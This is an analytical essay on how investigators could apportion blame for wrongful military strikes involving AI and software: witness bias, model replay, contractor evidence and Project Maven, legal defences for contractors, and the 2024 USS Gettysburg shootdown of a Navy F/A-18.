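People can also be wrong about the reasons for their choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but said they had chosen based on quality. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied its influence when asked about it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares such results with language models and notes that the participants were confident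 in reasons that demonstrably had not caused their choices.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain a choice by working out a sensible reason for it, as an onlooker would. An analyst who recalls relying on a perimeter wall may therefore be telling the investigator what analysts generally look for. Such an explanation is still right whenever the sensible reason happens to be the real one.

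Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to defend choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials they used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26 per cent of the swaps, and in many of the others they explained their "choice" by citing features that only the rejected face had, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

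People care much less about choosing a face in a few seconds than about approving a strike, so an officer would probably notice a swapped target more often than people notice a swapped face. The danger for an inquiry is a subtler swap, such as investigators showing an analyst the current version of a target file instead of the one from the day of approval. The analyst may then sincerely explain a decision that nobody made.

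### Expectation, stress and hindsight

Some errors begin in perception, before there is any choice to explain. Bruner and Postman (1949) flashed playing cards at students, including trick cards such as a black three of hearts. The students needed about four times as long to recognise the trick cards correctly as they did ordinary ones, and often confidently mistook a trick card for an ordinary one.

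Stress can make people rely more on what they expect. Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012) had 36 police officers decide whether to shoot at on-screen suspects who either fired a gun or surrendered. In half of the test, a device could fire small plastic pellets back at the officers. Under that threat, they shot more often at suspects who were surrendering, although their eye movements had not changed. The researchers concluded that the officers were acting more on what they expected than on what they saw. The "scenario fulfillment" theory explains the Vincennes crew's actions in much the same way.

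Memory then changes after the event. Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed students a film of a car crash and asked some how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, and others when they "smashed into" each other. A week later, 14 per cent of the first group and 32 per cent of the second remembered broken glass, though the film showed none.

Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement. Fischhoff (1975) gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and asked how likely each possible result had been. On average, those who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34 per cent, compared with about 57 per cent among those told that the British had won. An officer who now says that the target "always looked doubtful" may be sincere and yet have had no doubts at the time. The same bias affects investigators, who know from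 the start that the target was a school.

### Questioning the two kinds of witness

Copies of a model can all start from the same saved point, with no memory of earlier questions. Investigators can put a question to 1,000 copies, using ten different wordings, and remove the officer's remark from the input for half of them. This works only if someone kept that version of the model and its complete input. The 1,000 answers all come from the same model, so they are not independent evidence. If they all contain the same mistake, their number measures only how reliably the model makes it.

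A person has only one memory of an event, and each interview may alter it. Investigators get the best evidence by separating the witnesses, asking open questions early, and writing down each first account before the witness sees a recording or hears another version. Later accounts may add true details, but they may also include what the witness has since read in a newspaper.

People can, however, describe things that no log contains, such as a superior's tone of voice or a telephone call. They can also be held responsible for what they did, which gives them reason to take care beforehand and to protect themselves afterwards. An investigator has to allow for both. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model, but the model cannot be held responsible for a decision as an officer can.

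In the barracks case, the investigator could run the model 1,000 times with the officer's remark and 1,000 times without it. If the model called the building a barracks in 900 runs with the remark and 300 without, the remark affected its answer, regardless of what it wrote about walls and trucks. The investigator can't test in the same way whether the officer would have approved the strike without the model's answer, and has only the officer's recollection and any messages the officer sent before the missile landed.

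## Examining a system built jointly by a government agency and a contractor

To ask a language model the barracks question 1,000 times, an investigator needs the model, the program that assembled its input, and the documents used in that input. One company may own the model and another the program, while a military headquarters holds the documents. Any of them can refuse to hand over its part or may have changed it since the strike.

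### Who holds which evidence

Targeting software often starts in a government agency and ends up in a company's product. A research agency such as DARPA pays universities and companies to show that an idea works, and one of the armed services may then buy a production version. Contracts vary, but the evidence is usually divided among these organizations.

| Holder | What it usually has | What it usually lacks |
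|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Requirements, research code, trial results | Production code; records of use in combat |
| Main contractor | Production code, training data, build records (lists of the exact files in each release) | Classified files and messages from the operation |
| Subcontractors | Hosted models or single programs, with their version histories | Knowledge of how the main contractor combined their part with the rest |
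| Military user | Settings, databases, logs, orders | Source code; the reasons for design choices |

Even a weapon's manufacturer may know little about how it was used. After a Patriot missile killed Navy pilot Nathan White in 2003, his widow sued Raytheon, which makes the system. Raytheon then had to ask the Army for its investigation reports and the rules of engagement, according to *White v. Raytheon Company* (Stearns, 2008).

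Many organizations can hold records of a system. After USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, relatives of four passengers sued the United States and 12 contractors that had supplied the ship or its equipment. The defendants in *Nejad v. United States* (Tashima, 1989) included RCA, Raytheon, Unisys and Johns Hopkins University. A university that helped develop a system may have early test results that nobody else kept, but its role in development also makes it a poor choice as the independent examiner.

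### Faults at the handovers

Each organisation tests its own part, so a fault in the connection between two parts can escape all the tests. Suppose an agency trains a model that scores vehicles in images, and a contractor's platform marks every vehicle above a threshold as a missile launcher. The agency then delivers a new model that gives higher scores in general, and recommends raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.92. The contractor installs the model but leaves the threshold alone. (The figures are invented.)

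| Combination | Ordinary trucks marked as launchers, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Old model, threshold 0.80 | 20 |
| New model, threshold 0.92, as the agency tested it | 12 |
| New model, threshold 0.80, as troops use it | 90 |

The agency can truthfully report that the new model makes fewer mistakes, and the contractor that its platform marks every vehicle above the threshold and no others. Yet the troops' system makes 7.5 times as many of these errors as one would expect from the agency's test report. To decide who should have changed the threshold, an investigator would look at the interface specification, which sets out what one component sends and what the next expects.

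Information can also be lost when one system passes data to another. If a database sends the targeting program the date of the last review but not the date the image was taken, an old photograph looks recent on the screen, even though both programs work as designed.

Engineers may have tested a different version from the one troops used, as government auditors found with Aegis in 1988. Frequent updates make this more likely. A trial in March is weak evidence about the software a unit ran in June, unless someone can show that the relevant parts stayed the same.

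When an agency and a contractor build a system together, neither may take responsibility for a particular check. Before the Minab strike, some users reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, while Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data.

### A procedure for the examination

An investigator with authority over all the parties could proceed as follows.

1. Freeze all copies. The agency, the contractors and the military unit each save and hash what they hold before anyone installs an update. If troops still need the system, they can go on using it once a copy exists.
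2. Agree one inventory. All parties sign a single list of components, giving the version, hash and owner of each and the date it entered service.
3. Divide the decision logic by owner. For each step between the input and the approved target, the investigator lists who wrote the rule or trained the model, who chose the threshold, and who could change either.
4. Test each interface against its specification. The investigator sends known data across it and compares what arrives with what the specification promises.
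5. Have an outside team reproduce the result. The team assembles the system from the frozen copies and written instructions, without the builders at its side.
6. Record every refusal of access, with the item, the person who refused, the reason given and the question that remains open as a result.

In the truck example, the inventory would show the new model next to the old threshold. The division by owner would show that the agency controlled the scores and the contractor the threshold. The outside team could then run 1,000 truck images through the model and threshold together and count about 90 errors, a result that neither organisation's own tests had produced.

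The outside team also checks the instructions. If it has to call an engineer to get the system to work, the system depends on knowledge that was never written down, and the inventory is incomplete.

A company will protect a valuable trade secret whether or not it had anything to do with the error, so a refusal doesn't show that the missing item is damaging. It does limit the findings, though. Without the training data, an investigator may show that a model mistakes trucks on concrete for launchers, but not why. A company that won't release its code might still let the outside team run a sealed copy on the company's premises and take away the outputs. That is black-box access, but it allows many more tests than a printed report.

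Outsiders have fewer ways to respond to a refusal. According to Amnesty International USA, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would limit Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he released the Minab investigation.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how responsibility for the project has changed. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. In 2022 the government split the work between two of its own offices. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, produced the computer-vision models. The Chief Digital and AI Office paid for licences to the Maven Smart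 System, the platform that officers see, and managed its text functions.

On 9 March 2026, nine days after the Minab strike, the deputy defence secretary ordered that oversight of the platform move entirely to the Chief Digital and AI Office within 30 days. Anyone auditing a strike from February would therefore have to reconstruct the earlier arrangement and find out which office kept the records.

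From CSIS's description, an auditor could start dividing the decision logic like this.

| Part | Who supplied or owned it | What an auditor would request |
|---|---|---|
| Models that label objects in images | NGA, under the 2022 arrangement | Training images; test results for each type of object |
| Map, target workflow and strike options | Palantir | Build records; ranking methods; the screens that users saw |
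| Language model | Anthropic (Claude) | A saved copy of the deployed version |
| Functions built on the language model | Palantir, and possibly military users | Each function's instructions, author and history |
| Incoming intelligence | Many agencies (Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024) | Each record as it stood on the day |

An inventory could easily miss the functions built on the language model. Palantir's Maven Logic tool lets people build and release such functions without writing code. An officer could therefore have created part of the decision logic without Palantir or Anthropic ever seeing it. Palantir has also shown Maven taking in object detections from other companies' AI systems, which adds those companies to the list of owners.

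Published accounts don't make clear which part of Maven ranks targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) describes Maven as using Claude and other AI tools to generate targets and rank them by importance. That conflicts with The New York Times' report that Claude does not directly create targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) attributes the target lists and rankings to the combined system. The accounts may describe different functions, or a ranking program that works on material Claude has summarised. An auditor has to establish which part ranks targets before deciding whose code to test.

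The performance figures in CSIS's account concern speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An anonymous NGA official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. On the first day of the war with Iran, Maven helped American forces strike ten times as many targets as they could have before.

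CSIS gives no figure for how often Maven labels an object correctly, so these numbers can't support its statement that the platform can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour. Greater speed makes accuracy more important. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, made a similar point at a workshop in 2026: "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" If one target in 100 is wrong, a force that strikes 100 targets a day makes one error a day, and a force that strikes 1,000 a day makes ten. To keep errors to one a day, the faster force would have to cut its error rate to one in 1,000.

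Anthropic supplied the language model but could not track how it was used. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June 2026 that he did not know what role Claude had played in the Minab strike, saying, "We don't know exactly how these models were used." He also said that Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision had been followed. The Next Web points out that he could not know this without knowing what role Claude had played. He may have been relying on the terms of use or on what officials had told him, but neither would be evidence of what happened that day. Even if a human did make the decision, an auditor would need to know what Maven had shown that person.

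Unlike most investigators, Anthropic can examine the model's weights, but it cannot see the questions officers typed or the documents Maven attached to them, which are on classified networks. To replay the model's response, investigators would need the weights from Anthropic, the Palantir software that assembled the input, and the input itself from Central Command.

Any replay may also have to happen soon. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic has challenged the label in court, with mixed results. Palantir says its software can work with different models, so an officer might notice little change on the screen if Claude were replaced. But a replay on the new model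 would test a different system from the one Central Command used in February.

### The Army's command-and-control prototype

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a newer American system, shows how a joint project can lack evidence from the start. It is an Army network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a $100 million contract for a prototype in 2025, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies as partners. Anduril said it had a version working in a field test eight weeks later.

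*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, describes a memo that Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official, signed on 5 September 2025, calling the prototype "very high risk". According to the memo, any authorised user could open all the applications and data, whatever their security clearance, and the system did not log what they did. The platform also hosted other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

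The memo dealt mainly with intruders, but the missing log would also hamper an inquiry into a wrongful strike. If someone had changed a building's label from "school" to "barracks", investigators might be unable to find out who did it or when.

Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the problems. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. That could be true even if the applications running on it had hundreds of vulnerabilities, so an auditor should list and test each application separately. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, described the memo as part of a process for finding and reducing weaknesses. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the Army says it has reduced several of the risks. Repairs can't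 recover actions that nobody logged, so an investigator would need to know when logging began.

The division of responsibility has since become more complicated. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes four layers (applications, data, infrastructure and transport), each with its own Army programme manager. Two software prototypes are also competing, Anduril's in the 4th Infantry Division and Lockheed Martin's in the 25th. The Army's testers reported progress in all four layers after an exercise in January and February 2026, and planned to examine the system's vulnerabilities in later tests. The exercise used the 4th Infantry Division's version, so its results are weak evidence about Lockheed's software.

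### Rights to the code

An armed force that paid for a program may not be free to show the code to an outside examiner. Under American defence contracts, its right to do so depends largely on who paid to develop the software. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Government rights* (2014) sets out three standard licences for software written for the government, and the current rules still use them.

| Licence | Usual source of the money | Consequence for an examination |
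|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | Government only | The government may give the code to anyone |
| Government purpose rights | Government and contractor | The government may give the code to outsiders who work on a US government purpose |
| Restricted rights | Contractor only | The government may use the code in limited ways and usually needs permission to share it |

An outside laboratory working for a military inquiry could receive code in the middle category, but a UN mission probably could not. For ordinary commercial software, the government generally accepts the company's standard licence, which may not include the source code.

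The regulation applies the funding test to the smallest separable part, such as a single routine. One program can therefore contain code under all three licences, and an investigator may be able to read the routine that draws the map but not the one that ranks the targets. A right to use code is also no help if the contract never required the company to deliver it.

The rules are meant to balance two interests. A company that invests its own money wants to keep the results from competitors, and might refuse to sell to the armed forces if it can't. The government wants to repair and modify what it buys without depending on one supplier. Trade-secret law protects the company's interest more generally, and may cover training data and model weights as well as code. A confidentiality agreement can let an examiner see this material, but it limits what the examiner can publish.

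NGC2 doesn't fit neatly into the table because the Army bought the prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, which let it negotiate outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules. An auditor would have to read each agreement to learn what access the Army had secured.

### Secret evidence and the double black box

Classification protects information that could help an enemy, such as the conditions in which a missile defence fails. Military investigators can get security clearances, so classification is usually a smaller obstacle for them than for a victim's family. In a lawsuit, the government can also claim the state secrets privilege to keep such evidence out of the case.

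The state secrets privilege ended a suit over USS Stark, an American frigate that an Iraqi jet hit with two missiles in 1987, killing 37 of the crew. Sailors' families and others sued General Dynamics and other contractors, alleging defects in the ship's Phalanx gun. The plaintiffs produced 2,500 pages of public material, including statements from the ship's captain and two former company employees. Higginbotham (1992), in *Bareford v. General Dynamics Corporation*, accepted that a judge or jury might find problems or even wrongdoing in this evidence. But to prove a defect, the plaintiffs had to show what Phalanx was meant to do in that situation and why it failed. That required secret design and test data, so the court dismissed the case.

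In *White v. Raytheon*, the company argued that the Army had known and accepted Patriot's limits, and that the operators could have prevented the shootdown by following procedure. To prove this, it needed the specifications and the rules of engagement, which the Secretary of the Army had declared secret. Stearns accepted that White's widow could make an initial case from public information, but he dismissed the suit because he saw no practical way for Raytheon to defend itself fairly without revealing secrets. The court never decided whether the design or the operators were at fault.

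Safety board confidentiality can also keep a contractor's statements from a command investigation. It generally doesn't cover factual evidence such as logs and code, so investigators can still collect that themselves.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls the combination of secrecy and AI a "double black box". In *The Double Black Box*, Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja (2025) explain that the outer box is the traditional secrecy of national security work and the inner one is the AI system. In her book, Deeks asks how to hold the executive branch accountable for using AI in this setting, according to a review by Patel (2025). A court that gets access to a secret program may still be unable to tell why the program chose a target, and a computer scientist who could investigate it may never be allowed to see it.

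The Phalanx and Patriot cases show that secrecy alone can prevent an outside examination, even of older weapons. Secrecy is less of an obstacle to a military inquiry, which can get access to classified material. How much the inquiry can then learn about how the model reached its decision depends partly on earlier choices, such as whether anyone saved the model and its inputs. Contractors add another obstacle, because a security clearance doesn't entitle an investigator to a company's trade secrets.

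### The government contractor defence

In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court considered the case of a Marine pilot who drowned after a helicopter crash. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward. The Court ruled that a contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions. Each depends on documents that an investigator would also want.

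1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications. The agency's requirements and design approvals should show this.
2. The equipment conformed to them. The contractor's build and test records are the main evidence.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not. Fault reports and letters between the two can establish who knew what.

The defence protects the government's freedom to choose a design, including one that trades safety for performance. If contractors had to pay for those choices, they would also pass on the cost in higher prices. The third condition gives companies a reason to disclose the dangers they know about, but less reason to look for others.

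The first condition is hard to apply to learned models. The Court gave the example of a contract for an air conditioner that specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction. The contractor could add a safety feature without breaking the contract, so the defence would not normally apply. A contract that requires a classifier with 95 per cent accuracy but leaves the training data to the contractor seems closer to the air conditioner than to the helicopter hatch. The contractor would have a better argument if the agency chose the training images or approved the threshold.

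Some plaintiffs have tried to avoid *Boyle* by alleging a mistake in manufacture instead of design. *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co.* (1993) concerned Marines killed by a missile. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California found that deciding whether a manufacturing defect caused the deaths would mean examining when and how the military had chosen to use the missile, which was also secret.

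In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court returned to *Boyle* in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, a case about a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber worked for a Fluor subcontractor, and the Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him as its contract required. A lower court had dismissed an injured soldier's suit because Fluor was working under military command in a war. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, and held that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the very conduct at issue.

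The dissenting judges warned that Fluor would try to blame the military, and might demand sensitive documents and question commanders about their decisions. An auditor might welcome that evidence, but they considered the courts' involvement an intrusion on the government's power to wage war. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that the ruling also displaced broader protections in other appeals courts, and that Congress could restore them by law.

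### *Koohi* and the makers of Aegis

Families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States for negligence and the makers of Aegis for defects in its design. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both claims. Judge Reinhardt held that courts could hear such a case, but that Congress had kept the government immune from claims arising from wartime combat. This immunity applied whether or not the crew had acted carefully or identified the target correctly.

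Reinhardt gave three reasons for the immunity. Congress did not want fear of lawsuits to make troops cautious in battle. War harms so many innocent people that compensating only the few injured by negligence would make little sense. And few Americans would want to punish service members for harm they caused while defending their own lives.

He then extended the protection to the manufacturers. In his view, neither the United States nor its contractors owed a duty of care to people the military directed force against, and a suit against the makers of Aegis would create one. His first and third reasons apply less well to the manufacturers, since an engineer designing a display years before a battle has time to be careful and is not in danger. The decision ended the case before trial, so no jury compared the Aegis design documents with the tapes from the Vincennes.

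*Hencely* may have weakened *Koohi*, at least when the military did not direct the contractor's mistake. For example, an RCA engineer had wanted Aegis to display changes in altitude. *Boyle* could still protect RCA if the Navy had knowingly approved a design without that display, but if RCA had left it out on its own, a plaintiff today could argue that the military did not make that decision. The plaintiff in *Hencely* was an American soldier injured by an enemy, however, so the Supreme Court did not have to decide what a manufacturer owes to people whom American forces attack by mistake. A family that won that argument could still lose its case because of the state secrets privilege, as White's widow did.

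## Telling a design fault from a misapplied judgement

*Koohi* never settled whether the design of Aegis or the crew's judgement did more to bring down Iran Air Flight 655. Investigators face a similar question after every such error, and official statements often leave it open. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on 6 December 2026 the US military attributed the loss of an F-16 two days earlier to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. A badly designed program, old data, a broken part or a careless pilot could each cause incorrect targeting. To tell these causes apart, investigators need evidence that only one of them would produce.

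### Evidence that separates the causes

| Candidate cause | What investigators should find if it is true | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Design fault | The same error on other units with the same software, and in replay | Other units handle the same inputs correctly |
| Data fault | The error disappears in replay when they correct the data | The error remains after the correction |
| Maintenance or configuration fault | The error occurs on one unit only, which has a failed part or a wrong setting | Properly maintained units make the same error |
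| Misapplied judgement | The correct information was available, legible and timely, and comparable operators given the same display decide otherwise | Most comparable operators make the same decision |

These tests can give the wrong answer. A design fault may show up only in certain conditions, so a few correct results on other units don't rule it out. A freshly restarted Patriot system, for example, would probably have tracked the Scud at Dhahran despite its clock error. A maintenance fault can affect a whole fleet if every ship received the same bad batch of parts. A data fault doesn't rule out a design fault either. Correcting the Minab record would have taken the school off the target list, but that wouldn't settle whether the software should have warned users about old records.

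Misapplied judgement is the hardest of the four to prove. Investigators first have to show that the relevant information was available, legible and timely. This means that the person could have got it from a screen, a radio or a colleague, could have read and understood it under the conditions of that night, and that it arrived early enough to change the decision. Investigators then need to know what other people would have done. They could show the recorded displays to 20 crews, mixed with recordings of real missile attacks so that the crews don't guess the purpose. If 18 crews held fire, the original decision would look like a personal error, but if 15 fired, the display or the training would be a better place to look.

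### The shootdown on 22 December 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg commanded air defence for a strike group of warships and aircraft built around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The carrier entered the Red Sea on 14 December 2024 and the cruiser followed on the 18th. Three days later the group launched its first strike on the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew had expected, and the ships spent several hours defending themselves.

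Late that night, most of the aircraft had landed, but people aboard Gettysburg believed that all of them had. In *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, an analysis of the redacted Navy report, Indian Air Force officer Shukla (2026) says the ship detected two incoming tracks at 23:23 UTC (already 22 December local time), announced an engagement and fired its first missile at 23:24, and fired a second about 40 seconds later. Air Force Times puts both launches between 23:25 and 23:26.

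Gettysburg's crew thought they were firing at anti-ship cruise missiles. The first target was an F/A-18 that had been refuelling other jets. It was passing 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The aircrew saw the launch and assumed the ship was shooting at a drone or cruise missile. They ejected after the missile turned towards them. A second F/A-18 was five nautical miles behind. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, its pilot switched on the afterburners, and the missile fired at it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

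On the carrier, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on an object that others had labelled a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer overseeing the fight for the strike group's admiral, gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

### Three systems that should have identified the jets

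Gettysburg had three electronic systems that could have shown its crew the jets were friendly. Shukla reports that all three had known problems when the ship deployed.

| System | What the crew should have received | Reported problems |
|---|---|---|
| IFF Mode 5, a newer encrypted mode | A coded reply from each jet | An average of 11 failures a day in the week before; five in the last five hours, which nobody reported upward |
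| Link 16, a radio data link | Each jet's own report of its position and identity | Repeated losses, including one from about 18:00 to just after 21:00 |
| Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that shares radar measurements | A single track built from several ships' and aircraft's sensors | IFF replies sometimes failed to attach to its tracks |

The crew had trouble with ordinary radar too. A helicopter was landing on Gettysburg, so the ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shots. The radar on the E-2D, an early-warning aircraft overhead, also had problems. The team that had just taken over the watch did not know that the IFF system was failing. The Navy's investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

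This ignorance made a missing reply seem like stronger evidence of a missile than it was. Suppose, using invented figures, that a working IFF system gets a reply from 98 of every 100 friendly jets and never from a missile. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet, so a crew that started with even odds would put the chance of a missile at about 98 per cent. If the system is down half the time, silence is only about twice as likely from a missile, and the chance is about 66 per cent. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will still arrive at 98 per cent, even if it reasons perfectly from what it knows.

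Investigators need to know how long each failure lasted and, above all, what state the system was in during the two or three minutes before the shots. The average of 11 failures a day is not enough to work out the downtime, which would be less than an hour a day if each failure lasted five minutes and almost half the day if each lasted an hour.

### A software problem "across the board"

Repeated IFF failures could come from a design fault in the software or from badly maintained equipment on one ship. The best public evidence for a design fault comes from an unnamed Navy officer, who told reporters in December 2025 that the problem with how IFF worked with other systems "was not just a cruiser issue" and had turned up "across the board". Maintenance aboard Gettysburg is unlikely to explain a problem that also appeared on ships with different crews and parts.

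A second official said that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The money probably paid for more than the IFF repair, because the first official described a number of software faults found while more than 30 warships took part in months of combat. The spending shows that the Navy took the faults seriously, but not how much any of them contributed to this shootdown.

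DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*, a report from the Pentagon's operational test office, describes a March 2025 trial on another cruiser, USS Chosin. Aircraft-tracking exercises, some with a destroyer on the CEC network, revealed related problems in both Aegis and CEC. The office also judged one recent Aegis version not "operationally suitable" because it was unreliable and too often unavailable. The public report doesn't mention Gettysburg or IFF, and the details are classified. It supports the general claim that Aegis software had faults, but it can't show which fault affected the two jets.

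Gettysburg may also have had faults of its own. American Homefront Project's *Details remain murky on why a Navy cruiser launched a missile* (2025) describes it as the first ship to emerge from a years-long modernisation programme. New equipment can have installation errors unique to one ship. To tell such errors from a design fault, investigators could compare Gettysburg's failure rate with that of other cruisers running the same software. If the others also averaged 11 failures a day, the design would be the likely cause. If they averaged one, investigators would need to explain Gettysburg's higher rate, even if all the ships shared a lesser software problem.

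Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more specific account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, months before the Navy released its report. He wrote that three kinds of message kept getting stuck in the part of Aegis that handles identification: IFF replies, the jets' own Link 16 position reports, and reports from operators who identify aircraft by their radar emissions. He also wrote that the developers had delivered the software in a rush and that nobody had told the crew about the faults.

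By his account, two people aboard Gettysburg had identified the jet correctly. One operator received a positive IFF reply, but after the helicopter landing interrupted radar coverage, somebody labelled the same jet as a missile. Another recognised the jet's radar and apparently reported it by pressing a button, but the report got stuck in the computer. If either had spoken to the captain, the ship might have held fire. If his account is right, the shootdown was a failure of both the software and the watch team.

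Eyer also wrote that Gettysburg's missile system will not fire at any target that returns a valid Mode 5 reply. If so, a reply reaching that system would have stopped the launch whatever the captain believed, so the IFF failure passes the but-for test. But Eyer relied on unnamed people, and one detail he relayed, that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16, would suggest a fault in the aircraft rather than in the ship's software.

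Investigators could use the ship's logs to test much of this, if the logs record each stage in handling a reply. If the antenna received a reply but the consoles never showed it, they should look for a fault in the software or the connections between systems. If the antenna received nothing, they should check the jets' transponders, the antenna and the query. They could then replay the recorded signals on another copy of the same software. If the reply again failed to reach the consoles, the fault would be in the design.

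### The finding against the captain

The investigators concluded that the commanding officer's decision to shoot was wrong on "the totality of information available" to him. The report does not name the officer, Captain Justin Hodges. The investigators also wrote that "action at multiple levels" could have prevented his decision. According to the report, as quoted by The Washington Times, "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly.

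The jets' behaviour may have been among those data points. A speed of 300 knots is slow for an anti-ship cruise missile, and the first jet was flying an approach to the carrier. This is good evidence against the captain if Gettysburg's consoles showed it clearly, but much weaker evidence if the radar had picked up the jets again only seconds before he had to decide.

Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes another finding, that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. That finding is easier to accept, because the carrier's approach controllers had been in contact with the first jet. According to Eyer, somebody on the carrier said on the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for others to notice. The captain did not necessarily have the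 information that others in the strike group had, and it can't support a finding about his judgement unless someone passed it on in a form he could use.

The report also held that the captain could have understood and reduced the ship's equipment and training problems beforehand. This criticism concerns a separate decision, which he had days rather than seconds to make. A captain who knows that IFF fails several times a day can order the watch to check every unknown track with the carrier before firing, or at least make sure that each new team is told about the fault. If Hodges was told about the failures recorded in the watch officer's logbook, this criticism is stronger than the criticism of the shot. If his officers kept them from him, they bear part of the responsibility.

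He had less control over the training. Gettysburg spent seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, or about 15 per cent. The Navy had planned a ten-day joint exercise before the deployment but cut it to two days because it had too few ships to carry fuel, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). For longer periods, Shukla quotes 23 per cent of flying days in the first three months, and Air Force Times reports that the two ships spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart. By all three measures, the crew had little practice in recognising how this carrier's aircraft returned.

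The crew also knew little about that night's plan. Gettysburg took no part in planning the strike, and its crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing. The slides did not show the plan for the defensive fighters or the ranges at which one unit should hand a target to another. Hodges told investigators that he was surprised when commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defence, and that he called his superiors to voice concern.

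None of the published findings describes a test with other crews. Such a test would need to separate the effect of the captain's judgement from the effects of his team's training and of the team not knowing about the fault. In a hypothetical version, 20 crews in each group see the recorded displays.

| Crews | Warned about the IFF fault | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Trained regularly with the strike group | 1 of 20 fires | 6 of 20 fire |
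| Trained mostly apart from it | 5 of 20 fire | 15 of 20 fire |

Gettysburg's situation matches the bottom right cell, where 15 of 20 crews fire, so one captain's decision to do the same would be weak evidence of poor personal judgement. If only two of those crews had fired, the investigators' criticism of the captain would be much more convincing. A warning would have cut the number firing from 15 to five, and regular joint training would have cut it to six. Comparing Hodges only with well-trained, well-informed crews would therefore count the Navy's training decisions against him.

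The division of blame is therefore only partly convincing. Someone decided to fire at friendly aircraft, and the report gives some reason to think a more questioning team would not have fired. The equipment failures and the lack of joint training probably made that error much more likely, and the public evidence does not show that the captain's judgement mattered more than these factors.

### What the Navy left out

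The Navy removed names, punishments and many of the conclusions from the 152-page investigation before publishing it. Breaking Defense describes it as the most heavily redacted of the four reports released together on the Truman's deployment. Some cuts have an obvious justification, since a full description of when IFF fails would help an enemy. But the same passages might show how investigators decided whether a failure came from software, maintenance or a person.

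The Navy's summary gives a narrower explanation than the report does. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not challenge a doubtful decision firmly enough. It does not mention IFF, Link 16 or software, so a reader who saw only the summary would probably blame the crew. The Aviationist states that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article describes the IFF malfunction.

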